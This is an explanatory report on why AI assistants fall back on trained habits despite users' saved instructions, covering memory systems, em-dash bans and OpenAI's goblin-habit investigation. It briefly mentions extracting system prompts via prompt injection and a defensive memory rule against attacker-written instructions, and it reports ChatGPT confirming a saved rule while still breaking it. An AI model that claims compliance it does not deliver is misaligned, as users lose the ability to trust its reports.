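# Why AI assistants fall back on trained habits despite a user's saved instructions

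## What a saved instruction is and what it competes with

A standing instruction is one that a user saves in an AI assistant once and that applies to every later conversation until the user changes it. An example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* is "Always give me vegetarian recipes." An assistant does not always act on what a user has saved. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) describe an assistant that has stored a user's peanut allergy. When the user asks for a Thai dish in a later session, the assistant suggests pad thai topped with crushed peanuts.

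If an assistant suggests a food that a user's saved instructions list as an allergy, it has fallen back on its default, which is what it does when nobody has told it otherwise. Returning to the default despite a standing instruction is a reversion. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023), the post that launched the feature, warned that ChatGPT "might overlook instructions, or apply them when not intended". ChatGPT has since improved, but users still can't rely on it to follow a saved instruction. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for adherence to users' preferences, which rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026.

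Peanuts could end up in that recipe for quite different reasons. The product may never have shown the model the note, or the model may have received the note and produced its usual recipe anyway. Rewording the note won't help if the product never fetches it, and better fetching won't help if the model receives the note but doesn't follow it.

### How saved text reaches the model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The answer depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use it, and on its context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The context includes the conversation so far, the system prompt (the company's own instructions, placed at the start) and whatever else the product adds. Everything a user saves also goes into the context, and saving it doesn't change the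 weights. The product keeps the saved text between conversations and shows it to the model again later, which is known as persistent memory.

ChatGPT has several ways to save instructions. The oldest is custom instructions, a settings field whose text is added to every conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives the current limits as 1,500 characters for users on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 for the rest. Saved memories followed in 2024. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) got the model to print its system prompt and found a tool called "bio" in it. Text that the model sends to this tool appears in the "model set context" of later conversations. A more recent extracted prompt, DEJAN's *GPT-5 System Prompt*, includes the same tool and adds a requirement that the model write only plain text to it.

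In April 2025 ChatGPT also began to draw on past chats that the user had never asked it to remember. Johann Rehberger's investigation indicated that it kept a detailed summary of the user's history and inserted it at the start of each new chat, rather than searching old conversations, as Willison (2025) had first guessed in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new version in mid-2026, is named after the background process that writes such summaries. The new version revises them over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This is useful for travel plans but risky for rules, because the summariser may reword the user's "never".

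By late 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the summary as the standard experience and the itemised list of saved memories as a "legacy" one. ChatGPT selects relevant context when that is likely to improve the answer, rather than consulting the whole history for each response. Custom instructions remain separate, as direct guidance from the user. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends explicitly saving a memory for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, rather than relying on a remark in an old chat.

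Claude has a field called "Instructions for Claude", and Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* says that instructions entered there will apply to all of a user's conversations. Claude's memory is a list of short files, one per topic, which the user can open, correct or delete. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude now adds to these files during a chat instead of summarising the conversation afterwards. A few business customers still have the older system, a synthesis that Claude updates every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats by retrieval, which means selecting stored text to place in the context for the current request.

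Google's Gemini has a feature called Personal Intelligence, which draws on the user's "instructions for Gemini", past chats and connected apps such as Gmail. The user can turn all of it off for a single chat. Google says that before answering, Gemini analyses the prompt and determines whether the saved information or past chats apply to it.

The clearest evidence that saved instructions and memories are only text is that users can move them from one company's assistant to another's. Willison (2026) reproduces the prompt Anthropic provides for importing memories from a rival assistant. The user pastes it into the other product, which writes out its stored entries, and then gives the result to Claude. However, OpenAI also uses information from people's custom instructions to train later models, so that they learn to adapt to such instructions "without overdoing it". This training changes the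 model's weights for everyone and teaches it how far to defer to instructions in general, but it does not teach it one person's rule about peanuts.

### The words around the note

Products usually wrap a saved instruction in a few sentences on what the text is and how the model should treat it. Users don't normally see this wrapper. The best-known example is from ChatGPT's custom instructions, because a developer called swyx extracted it on the day the feature launched in July 2023. Willison quotes it in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*. The wrapper described the user's text as a profile that appears in all conversations and is therefore "not relevant to 99% of requests". Before answering, the model was to "quietly think about" whether the request was directly related, related, tangentially related or unrelated to the profile.

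The relatedness test has a sensible purpose, since someone who has mentioned teaching third grade does not want it brought up in answers about car insurance. But the test depends on topic, and many standing instructions have no topic. "Never use bullet points" applies to nearly every request, though few requests are about formatting, so a model that followed the wrapper faithfully would have had grounds to ignore the rule most of the time. The wording Willison quotes covers information users gave about themselves, so the problem would have affected rules that people had entered along with those facts.

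Public knowledge of the current wrappers is incomplete, and much of it comes from leaks. Willison quotes a GPT-5 prompt that he thought was accurate but could not confirm. It sets a level of detail for answers, then tells the model to treat that level only as a default and defer to any requirements from the user. On this point, the user's instructions take priority over the company's, which is roughly the reverse of the 2023 wording.

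Anthropic publishes the core of its system prompts, and *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a Korean page with the prompt itself in English, shows how much other text accompanies a user's saved note. The prompt runs to thousands of words. It includes instructions to keep answers brief, use minimal formatting and avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", along with rules for handling distress, copyright and politics. The user's request explicitly takes priority on formatting, so Claude should always leave out bullet points or bold text when a person asks for none. The prompt mentions that users can store preferences about tone and format, but the published text does not include the words that introduce a saved memory to the model.

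LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, publishes the wrapper text it puts around saved memories. LangChain's *MEMORY_SYSTEM_PROMPT* warns the model that remembered text may be outdated, wrong or written by someone other than the user, and tells it to treat that text as reference material, not as system instructions. If a memory conflicts with the user's current message, the model should follow the message. This is a reasonable defence, since an attacker who can write to the memory file could otherwise give the agent orders. However, it also means that a genuine rule from the user carries the same warning as a forged one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may do something similar with older notes. *Memory System*, an outside analysis and not a strong source, reports that Claude Code adds a caveat about accuracy to any note more than a day old, including corrections from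 the user.

### What training puts on the other side

A saved instruction competes with habits the model learned in training. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more likely. The model therefore becomes likely to produce phrases and patterns that are common in that text. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a much smaller set of examples chosen to show how an assistant should answer.

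In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like the ones that score well. The score, called the reward signal, may come from human raters, a second model that imitates the raters, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs. If raters tend to prefer answers with lists, the model will write more lists for all users.

A trained disposition is a tendency that training has put into the weights in any of these ways, whether or not anyone wrote it down as a rule or even wanted it. It has an advantage over any saved note because it is present in every conversation without having to be retrieved, and it has no wrapper with instructions to doubt it.

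Tests of memory systems show models falling back on default answers. *FinPerMA* (2026), a benchmark of personalised memory, uses multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option corresponds to a known kind of error. The most common error is the "zero-memory default", the option a model would pick without any information about the user. Feng and colleagues find a related pattern in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, when it has the user's whole conversation history as input. It uses preferences better when they fit the stereotype of the user's group, and tends to give the stereotypical answer when they don't. The pattern reverses when the same model is paired with a dedicated memory system, which suggests that a note in the right form can override the habit.

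### A log-odds illustration

Log-odds help explain why an instruction can have a real effect and still look as if the model ignored it. If the model shows a habit on a given occasion with probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and subtracting 1 divides them by about 2.7. This scale is convenient because the effects of independent pieces of evidence can be added together.

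Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give some reason to think of models this way. They treat the context as evidence about which pattern of behaviour to follow, and use Bayes' rule in its logarithmic form:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the model's training, and the likelihood ratio is how strongly the context favours one pattern over the other. In a test of this idea, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, was given up to 128 sample exchanges, each showing a persona it would not normally adopt. Its answers barely changed at first, then shifted quickly, then levelled off. Steady addition in log-odds produces this S-shaped curve when converted to probabilities, and the fitted formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with results held back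 from the fitting. Because the models were small and the test used repeated examples rather than a single saved sentence, this report uses the formula only for its general shape.

As an invented example, suppose training gives a habit log-odds of 4, so that it appears 98% of the time. An instruction that lowers the log-odds by 3 leaves them at 1, and the habit still appears 73% of the time. The instruction has cut the odds by a factor of twenty, but the user still sees the habit in most answers and concludes that the model never read the instruction. An instruction twice as strong would lower the log-odds by 6, to −2, and the habit would appear 12% of the time.

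Even a 12% chance of a slip adds up over a long answer. If an answer had ten places where a favoured word or punctuation mark could appear, and those places were independent, the chance of at least one slip would be about 72%. Against a weaker habit that starts at an even chance, the weaker instruction's shift of 3 would lower the chance of a slip to about 5%. The same instruction, stored and worded the same way, may therefore work perfectly on one subject and fail on another because the habits started at different strengths.

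### Five points of failure

A standing instruction can fail at five points between the user's request and the answer: the assistant doesn't save it, doesn't retrieve it, doesn't see that it applies, gives something else priority, or accepts it but doesn't carry it out. The arithmetic above describes only the last of these failures.

Sometimes a note is *not written* because of policy. By default Claude does not store anything about health, so it would not remember a peanut allergy mentioned in passing after the conversation ended unless the user had turned on a setting for sensitive topics. Details can also be lost by accident when a memory system compresses what the user said. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts", which a system may shorten to "allergic to peanuts", omitting how severe the allergy is. Preferences seem to suffer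 more from this than facts do. In *FinPerMA*, a memory system called memos matched a model with the full history on factual recall (27.7 against 27.1) but scored 31.9 against 52.9 on keeping track of preferences. Storing everything does not fully solve the problem, because *PRAGMA* (2026) found that although systems that rewrite and compress conversations lose information, the model often uses what is left better than it uses fuller records.

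Custom instructions are in the context every time, but the product selects which memories to include and can leave out a relevant one. For example, a request for dinner ideas may not retrieve an allergy the user mentioned in a chat about an email. In one system that Feng and colleagues examined, failed retrieval accounted for nearly half of the failures on plainly stated preferences.

A model can also have a note in its context but fail to recognize that it applies. A note about a pollen allergy is relevant to a request to plan a spring picnic, even though the note doesn't mention picnics and the request doesn't mention pollen. The 2023 wrapper made this failure more likely. Pushing models to apply notes more readily can cause the opposite problem. When Willison asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume, it added a large "Half Moon Bay" sign to the picture because he had mentioned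 being in that town in earlier chats.

An instruction is *outranked* when something with more authority contradicts it. The order of authority is called the instruction hierarchy, and a user's saved instructions are not at the top of it. For example, according to *Set custom instructions*, a documentation page from the French AI company Mistral, the instructions in an active skill (a stored procedure for a particular kind of task) take precedence over the user's custom instructions. An assistant that ignores a saved instruction for this reason may be working as its maker intended.

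In the remaining case, the model accepts the saved instruction but does not carry it out. The instruction is available to the model and nothing outranks it. The model may even repeat it correctly, but the habit still appears in the answer.

OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) suggests asking the assistant what it remembers as a way of managing memory. A correct reply shows that the note exists and that a direct question can retrieve it, but it proves very little about whether the assistant will act on it. Feng and colleagues tested this with 1,000 preferences of invented users and 16 systems. They asked about each preference directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?") and, in a separate session, set a task where it should matter, such as planning a picnic. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. The figure for GPT-4o-mini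 with the full history was 16.3%, and a memory system called Mem0 raised it to 54.6%. Systems were worst at using preferences about health. Garg and colleagues, by contrast, saw few failures once the right memory was in place, but most of their questions were directly about the stored fact, which is easier than applying it to a task.

Feng and colleagues then took 722 cases in which Mem0 had passed the question and failed the task, and removed one possible cause at a time. Supplying the original stretch of conversation fixed 31% of them, so retrieval had failed in those cases. Another 53% were fixed only when the researchers replaced the conversation with a plain statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy". This is an oracle condition, in which the model receives the correct preference directly, ruling out memory as the cause of any remaining failure. The other 16% failed even then.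 The model was old and small, and a current one would probably do better. The 16% also combines two kinds of failure that produce the same answer. The model may not connect pollen with picnics, or it may make the connection and recommend a meadow anyway.

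## ChatGPT and the instruction to avoid em dashes

The em dash is the long dash that sets off part of a sentence. Many people don't want it in text they get from ChatGPT, because readers take it as a sign that a machine did the writing. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, points out that most keyboards have no key for it. Typing one often takes a person extra effort, while a language model produces it like any other token. A ban on em dashes is a useful test of whether a model follows a standing instruction, because it applies to nearly every answer and violations are easy to see.

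### The complaints and the announcement

In a typical complaint on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a user reported that ChatGPT kept using em dashes in the same thread where it had repeatedly confirmed that it understood and had saved the instruction not to. Unless the thread had exceeded the context window, the instruction was still in the model's input, so a failure to store or retrieve it can't explain the dashes. Another user suggested telling ChatGPT that it was a student who would automatically fail for using an em dash, and admitted that this was ridiculous but sometimes worked.

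OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) described the new models as "better at adhering to custom instructions" and gave an example in which the user asks for six words in every reply. GPT-5 broke the rule in its next answer, while GPT-5.1 Instant kept it throughout the short exchange. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, conceded in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that custom instructions "didn't always work the way they should", with em dashes as the first example. She promised that they would now "stick across multiple turns".

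Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" if the user's custom instructions rule out em dashes. He called this a "small-but-happy win" in the post, which Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em-dash habit, because punctuation matters* reproduces. OpenAI was more careful on Threads, where it described ChatGPT as "now better at not using em dashes" when custom instructions ask for that, as quoted in Heise's *Sam Altman*.

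Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that users replied to Altman's post with examples of ChatGPT still using em dashes despite the instruction. OpenAI had also made ChatGPT write an apology for "ruining the em dash", and the apology contained one. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the post had more than 274,000 views that same day. With that many views, some failures would turn up even if the instruction nearly always worked. The examples therefore show that the instruction sometimes failed, but not how often.

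### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's announcements don't explain how the company made the improvement. Gizmodo guessed that it had found a way to weight custom instructions more heavily. That may be right, but heavier weighting could mean extra training in following such instructions or just new wording around the user's text, and nobody outside the company can tell which. Digital Trends added that a request made only in the chat might not hold. OpenAI's statements mention only custom instructions and don't say that other requests fail.

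Edits to ChatGPT's custom instructions now apply to conversations already under way, a documented change that did not involve the model. Previously, edits applied only to new conversations, so if a user added the ban on em dashes partway through a chat and continued there, the model never received it from the settings. Some of the old complaints may have arisen this way.

ChatGPT's default use of em dashes did not change. The sample replies in the GPT-5.1 launch post still contain them, including one right after "I've got you, Ron". Gizmodo noted that OpenAI had taught ChatGPT to stop using em dashes when a user asked, but not to use them more sparingly otherwise. In the log-odds illustration, the instruction now had a larger effect, while the habit was as strong as before.

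### How later models behave

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays that several companies' models wrote in February and March 2026. Four of the models wrote under three conditions: with no restriction, with a ban on Markdown (markup for headings, bullet points and bold text), and with the same ban plus the sentence "Do not use em dashes."

| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
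|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No Markdown, no em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23. GPT-5.4 was well below that without any instruction, so by then OpenAI had also weakened the default, at least in the bare model that developers use. Claude Opus 4.6 used em dashes almost as heavily as DeepSeek V3 by default, but used none when told not to. A strong default therefore doesn't always override an instruction. The result also depends on how strongly the model has been trained to follow the instruction.

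Nobody knows for certain where the habit came from. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen if you tell it not to use* suggested that em dashes might be common in the training text. Freeburg argues that models learn from Markdown documents to mark boundaries with dashes of all kinds, and that they keep using em dashes when formatting is banned because the em dash is also ordinary punctuation. There is better evidence that fine-tuning affects the habit. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words before fine-tuning and none after it, while other companies' finished models use them freely.

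The ban in this experiment was part of the request itself, which is easier for a model to follow than a rule in the settings that has to hold through a long conversation. The counts also stop at GPT-5.4, and complaints about later models concern other habits. On OpenAI's forum, ginasandra reports in *Why does personalization work perfectly one day and get ignored the next?* that GPT-5.5 adopts the requested tone one day and summarises the user's day back to them the next, against clear instructions. *Pourquoi ChatGPT finit-il (trop) souvent par faire exactement ce que vous lui* (Claessens, 2026), published in the French outlet Clubic in late November, was still explaining why ChatGPT forgets requests to be brief or to avoid bullet lists.

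### Why a style ban is hard to keep

A model that leaves peanuts out of a recipe has to get one or two choices right. An em dash could appear at almost any pause in a sentence, so the model has to keep the ban again and again in the same answer. If a text has n places where a dash could go, and the model slips at each with probability s, independently of the others, then

chance of a clean text = (1 − s)ⁿ

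If each text has 40 places where an em dash could go, and ChatGPT has a 1% chance of using one at each place, 67% of texts will have no em dashes. With a 5% chance, only 13% will have none. For 95% of texts to have none, ChatGPT could use an em dash at only about one place in 780.

This is why a large improvement can look like none. If a model would normally put a dash at 30% of the 40 places, or 12 per text, an instruction that lowers the rate to 5% leaves an average of two. That removes five sixths of the dashes, but 87% of the texts still contain at least one.

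The explicit ban cut GPT-4.1's em dashes by two thirds, to 3.86 per 1,000 words. If those were scattered at random, only about 2% of 1,000-word essays would have none. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because dashes are likely to cluster, with each one making another more likely. Longer essays seem to do worse than a constant rate would predict. When Freeburg asked for 5,000-word essays, GPT-4.1's rate under the ban rose to 6.97 per 1,000 words, though that test covered only three topics.

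Even a low slip rate adds up over many conversations. At 0.1%, a text with 40 places where an em dash could go will have none 96% of the time, but someone who gets ten such texts a day will find one on about one day in three. Altman could have seen the instruction work every time he tried it while other users honestly reported that it had failed.

### Whether naming the forbidden thing backfires

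Many users suspect that telling a model "no em dashes" makes it more likely to use them, much as people who are told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. The question matters to companies too, since OpenAI has used a prompt line banning goblins by name. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) was early to raise the concern that mentioning a topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to bring it up, even when the prompt forbids it.

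*Is My AI Getting Snarky?*, from LSAC, the organisation behind the US law school admission test, gives an anecdote about a user whose custom instructions banned the word "akin". The ban worked for months, until ChatGPT said in an answer about replacing some business software that it would not be using the word "akin".

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested whether telling a model not to mention a word makes the word more likely to appear. They told nine open models "do not mention X", added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and then measured the probability that the model would produce X next. X was more likely soon after the ban, especially if the text in between was on a related subject. However, they compared this with X's probability after the longest stretches of text, so part of the rise may only reflect that X had appeared recently. The models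 didn't write answers in this test, and several were small and old. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed little or no effect.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, did check what the model wrote. The test used 2,500 questions with one obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, not to use that word. Rana first measured P₀, the probability of the word without the ban, and then sampled 16 answers to each question with the ban in place. The chance of a violation followed

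p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)

where σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. The formula gives about 5% for a word the model would hardly ever have used and 45% for one it was certain to use. The ban is weakest where the user needs it most.

Naming the word made it more probable in 27% of the cases where the model broke the ban and 13% of the cases where it complied. Overall, naming the word backfired on about one question in six. A more common failure, at 40%, was that the ban clearly lowered the word's probability but not by enough. These bans were also harder to follow than a style rule, because the forbidden word was the only good answer, while a writer can nearly always use a comma instead of a dash.

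The card game Taboo is closer to ordinary writing, since players must describe a word without using certain related words but can choose others. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had models play it in Italian with 194 cards. When the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, 34.0% of the descriptions by Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, happened to avoid them. When the prompt listed the words and banned them, 91.2% did, so naming the words didn't usually backfire in this test. For gpt-oss-20b, the ban worked 72.2% of the time when the model answered immediately and 97.4% when it could reason first, perhaps because reasoning lets a model plan around a word before writing the sentence.

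So users don't need to avoid the words "em dash" for fear of prompting the model to use more of them. In Freeburg's counts too, naming the mark reduced its use further in all four models.

### Whether a positive wording does better

The usual advice is to say what the model should do instead. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends stating the target first and keeping "do not" for hard limits, but doesn't test this advice. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed more than 99% of coding rules that agreed with their habits and noticeably fewer of those that didn't. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because the second requires the model to suppress something it was about to do.

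In the most careful comparison, *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same requirement in different words. When asked to include a keyword exactly once, six models complied 77.4% of the time with a positive wording, 55.3% with "do not" and 44.3% with "avoid". When they failed under "avoid", the models mostly left the keyword out altogether, which is the opposite of what the white bear theory predicts.

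Other results from the same experiments suggest that positive wording alone doesn't fully explain the improvement. For answers of an exact length, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for "avoid". In a test that asked for strictly formatted data, "avoid" had the highest compliance, at 20.6% compared with 13.1% for the positive wording. Zhan and colleagues were also indirectly asking for something to be present, whereas a ban on em dashes requires something to be absent.

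None of these studies compared "use commas" with "do not use em dashes", but their results favour a short, direct instruction that combines the two, such as "Use commas or full stops, never em dashes." The first half tells the model what to write instead, and the second makes clear that there are no exceptions.

Better wording can only make slips less frequent, but a program can detect and block the em dash because it is a single character. Candussio and colleagues tested this kind of blocking in the game Taboo by setting the probability of forbidden words to zero while the model wrote. Gemma's compliance rose to 98.5%, and nearly all the remaining failures came from a different mistake, giving away the word the other player had to guess.

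## How OpenAI's models learned to mention goblins

OpenAI has traced one of its models' verbal habits to its source, which nobody has done for ChatGPT's em dashes. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, attributes the habit to a reward signal meant for one optional personality. The habit also appeared in responses to people who had never chosen that personality.

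### The investigation

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT spoke to them in an oddly familiar way, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can nearly triple in use and still be rare, and OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

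The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users complained of seeing the word "goblin" in "almost every conversation". OpenAI found that mentions of creatures were especially common in answers to people who had selected ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt asked for a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it.

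The prompt could explain some of the goblin mentions, but they also seemed to increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it gave higher scores to the answers that contained those words.

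Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that the tasks that prompt mentions of goblins also tend to score well, but it can't show whether the reward favored the word or the style around it. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, so a reward for playfulness would score it higher even if the goblin added nothing to the score. The effect on the model could be much the same either way. When the score applies to a whole answer, training makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that didn't raise the score.

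OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favored goblins. The reward also can't be the habit's only source, because a model has to mention goblins occasionally before training can reinforce it. According to Gizmodo, some users had been noticing the creatures for at least a year by April 2026, which would mean they appeared well before GPT-5.1.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in the context. During training, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins with and without that prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same relative proportion. The model had therefore learned to mention goblins even without the prompt.

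Suppose, for illustration, that training raises the rate of goblin mentions under the Nerdy personality from one per 100 responses to five. If the rate in other responses starts 78 times lower, the same fivefold rise takes it from one per 7,800 responses to one per 1,560. Someone using Nerdy would soon notice, but most other users would see nothing unusual for months. Nerdy's share of all goblin mentions wouldn't change, so a habit can spread across all settings and still look specific to one.

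A fivefold rise in a rare behavior adds about 1.6 to its log-odds, whatever the starting rate. In this example, training added this amount both with and without the Nerdy prompt, and the prompt itself added about 4.4 more. This is roughly what one would expect if training had strengthened the habit in general instead of tying it to the prompt. The same weights produce every answer, so a change made under one prompt can affect answers under all the others unless something in training prevents it.

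OpenAI also describes a feedback loop, in which text that a model has written becomes training data:

1. The reward for the Nerdy personality gives high scores to playful answers.
2. Some of those answers contain a goblin, and training reinforces it along with the rest of the answer.
3. The model then writes goblins in more of its rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses model-written rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
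5. Training on these examples makes goblins more likely still, and the resulting answers can go into a later round of fine-tuning.

At the fourth step, the habit no longer depends on the reward. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every word in an example, with no score for playfulness, so the model learns to mention goblins even if the goblin had nothing to do with why someone chose the example. The examples can also pass the habit to a new model. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of frogs were legitimate.

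OpenAI doesn't say how much of the spread came directly from reinforcement learning and how much came through recycled data. It says the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. The most direct test would be to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward and measure how often it mentions goblins, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

Experiments on Google's Gemini make the fine-tuning part of the explanation more plausible. Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning, though it doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* looks at how one model passes traits to another. The researchers took Gemini 3 Flash as it was after pretraining and fine-tuned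 it on 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo, an open model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the new model picked up a known Gemini habit of doubting that the year is really 2026. The new model didn't pick up the habit when the researchers used the same prompts with the answers from Olmo's own training data, which shows that the habit had passed through Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

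OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Based on the shares above, retiring it would remove about two thirds of the goblin mentions without any change to the model's weights, because users who had chosen Nerdy would now see them only at the ordinary rate.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did when the Nerdy personality was not in use. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, so the model learned the habit before the company knew what to remove.

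OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added a line to the developer prompt, Codex's equivalent of a system prompt. Gizmodo quotes the line, which appeared twice and told the model never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". This fix needs no retraining and is easy to undo. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, for anyone wanting to "let the creatures run free". Removing the lines would have this effect only if the model's weights still held the habit of mentioning goblins.

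The developer line works much like a user's standing instruction, by adding text to the context to counter a trained habit. Negative instructions like this usually make a habit rarer without removing it, and the line has no effect in products whose prompts omit it.

OpenAI's investigation traced an unwanted default, but it didn't measure how often users' saved notes fail. OpenAI counted mentions of creatures in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and did not report whether any of the users who got them had asked for none. In the log-odds formula, the investigation helps explain how the prior odds of a habit rise, but not how far a saved note lowers them. A user whose custom instructions asked for a serious tone may have had a stronger habit to overcome after GPT-5.1 than before it, but nobody has published figures on how often such instructions failed.

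OpenAI also changed its training, removing the reward that favoured goblins and filtering out training data containing creature words. Unlike the prompt line, this can weaken the habit in every product, even for people who have saved no instructions. It is also much slower, since it helps only models trained afterwards. GPT-5.5 was trained too early to benefit, so OpenAI's April report couldn't show how well the change worked.

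An experiment by Rosser and Lee gives some reason to doubt the filtering half of that remedy. They tried to remove habits from Olmo by finding and deleting the fine-tuning examples that displayed them, then training again. Most of the habits barely changed, including bold formatting and a tendency to tell people "your feelings are valid". These habits are much more like mentioning goblins than most of the behaviour that safety researchers study.

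Google DeepMind got a similar result with the date habit. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two sets of answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the doubts about 2026, while using Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest got rid of them. But when the researchers dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the others, the doubts stayed almost as common as before. They think related behaviour in the remaining examples "leaks in", though they don't know whether it comes from milder versions of the habit or from a more general impression of what kind of assistant would write such answers. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* likewise cites experiments in which a model's written reasoning passed on goals and values even after researchers had tried to filter them out.

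A filter for creature words could have the same problem. Deleting every example that mentions a goblin leaves the rest of the playful style, and the raccoons and pigeons suggest that the style can lead to mentions of other animals. Removing the reward is probably the more important half of OpenAI's remedy, because it stops training from producing new examples. The Gemini results also support replacing the affected answers with answers from a model without the habit, so that the new model learns what to write instead.

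### Why intended traits often stay narrow

Companies that want a trait to spread often find that it doesn't. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a post on research priorities from the Anthropic group that studies what happens inside models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This evidence doesn't come from a controlled comparison, but it seems to contradict the goblin story. The training algorithm has no information about which traits anyone intended, so intention alone can't explain the difference.

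Part of the contradiction may come from judging generalisation by different standards. Mentions of goblins were about 78 times rarer outside the Nerdy personality than inside it. People notice a single stray mention, whereas a trait like honesty is useful only if it appears nearly every time it's needed. If a company trained a model to be honest in one setting and honesty was 78 times rarer everywhere else, it would call the result narrow, and by that standard the goblins hardly generalised.

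Researchers look for places where an intended trait is missing, but OpenAI investigated the goblin mentions because they had become so common. If another tic had stayed within the Nerdy personality, it would have passed for part of the joke, and nobody would have written a report about it. One famous accident is therefore a poor guide to how often accidental habits spread.

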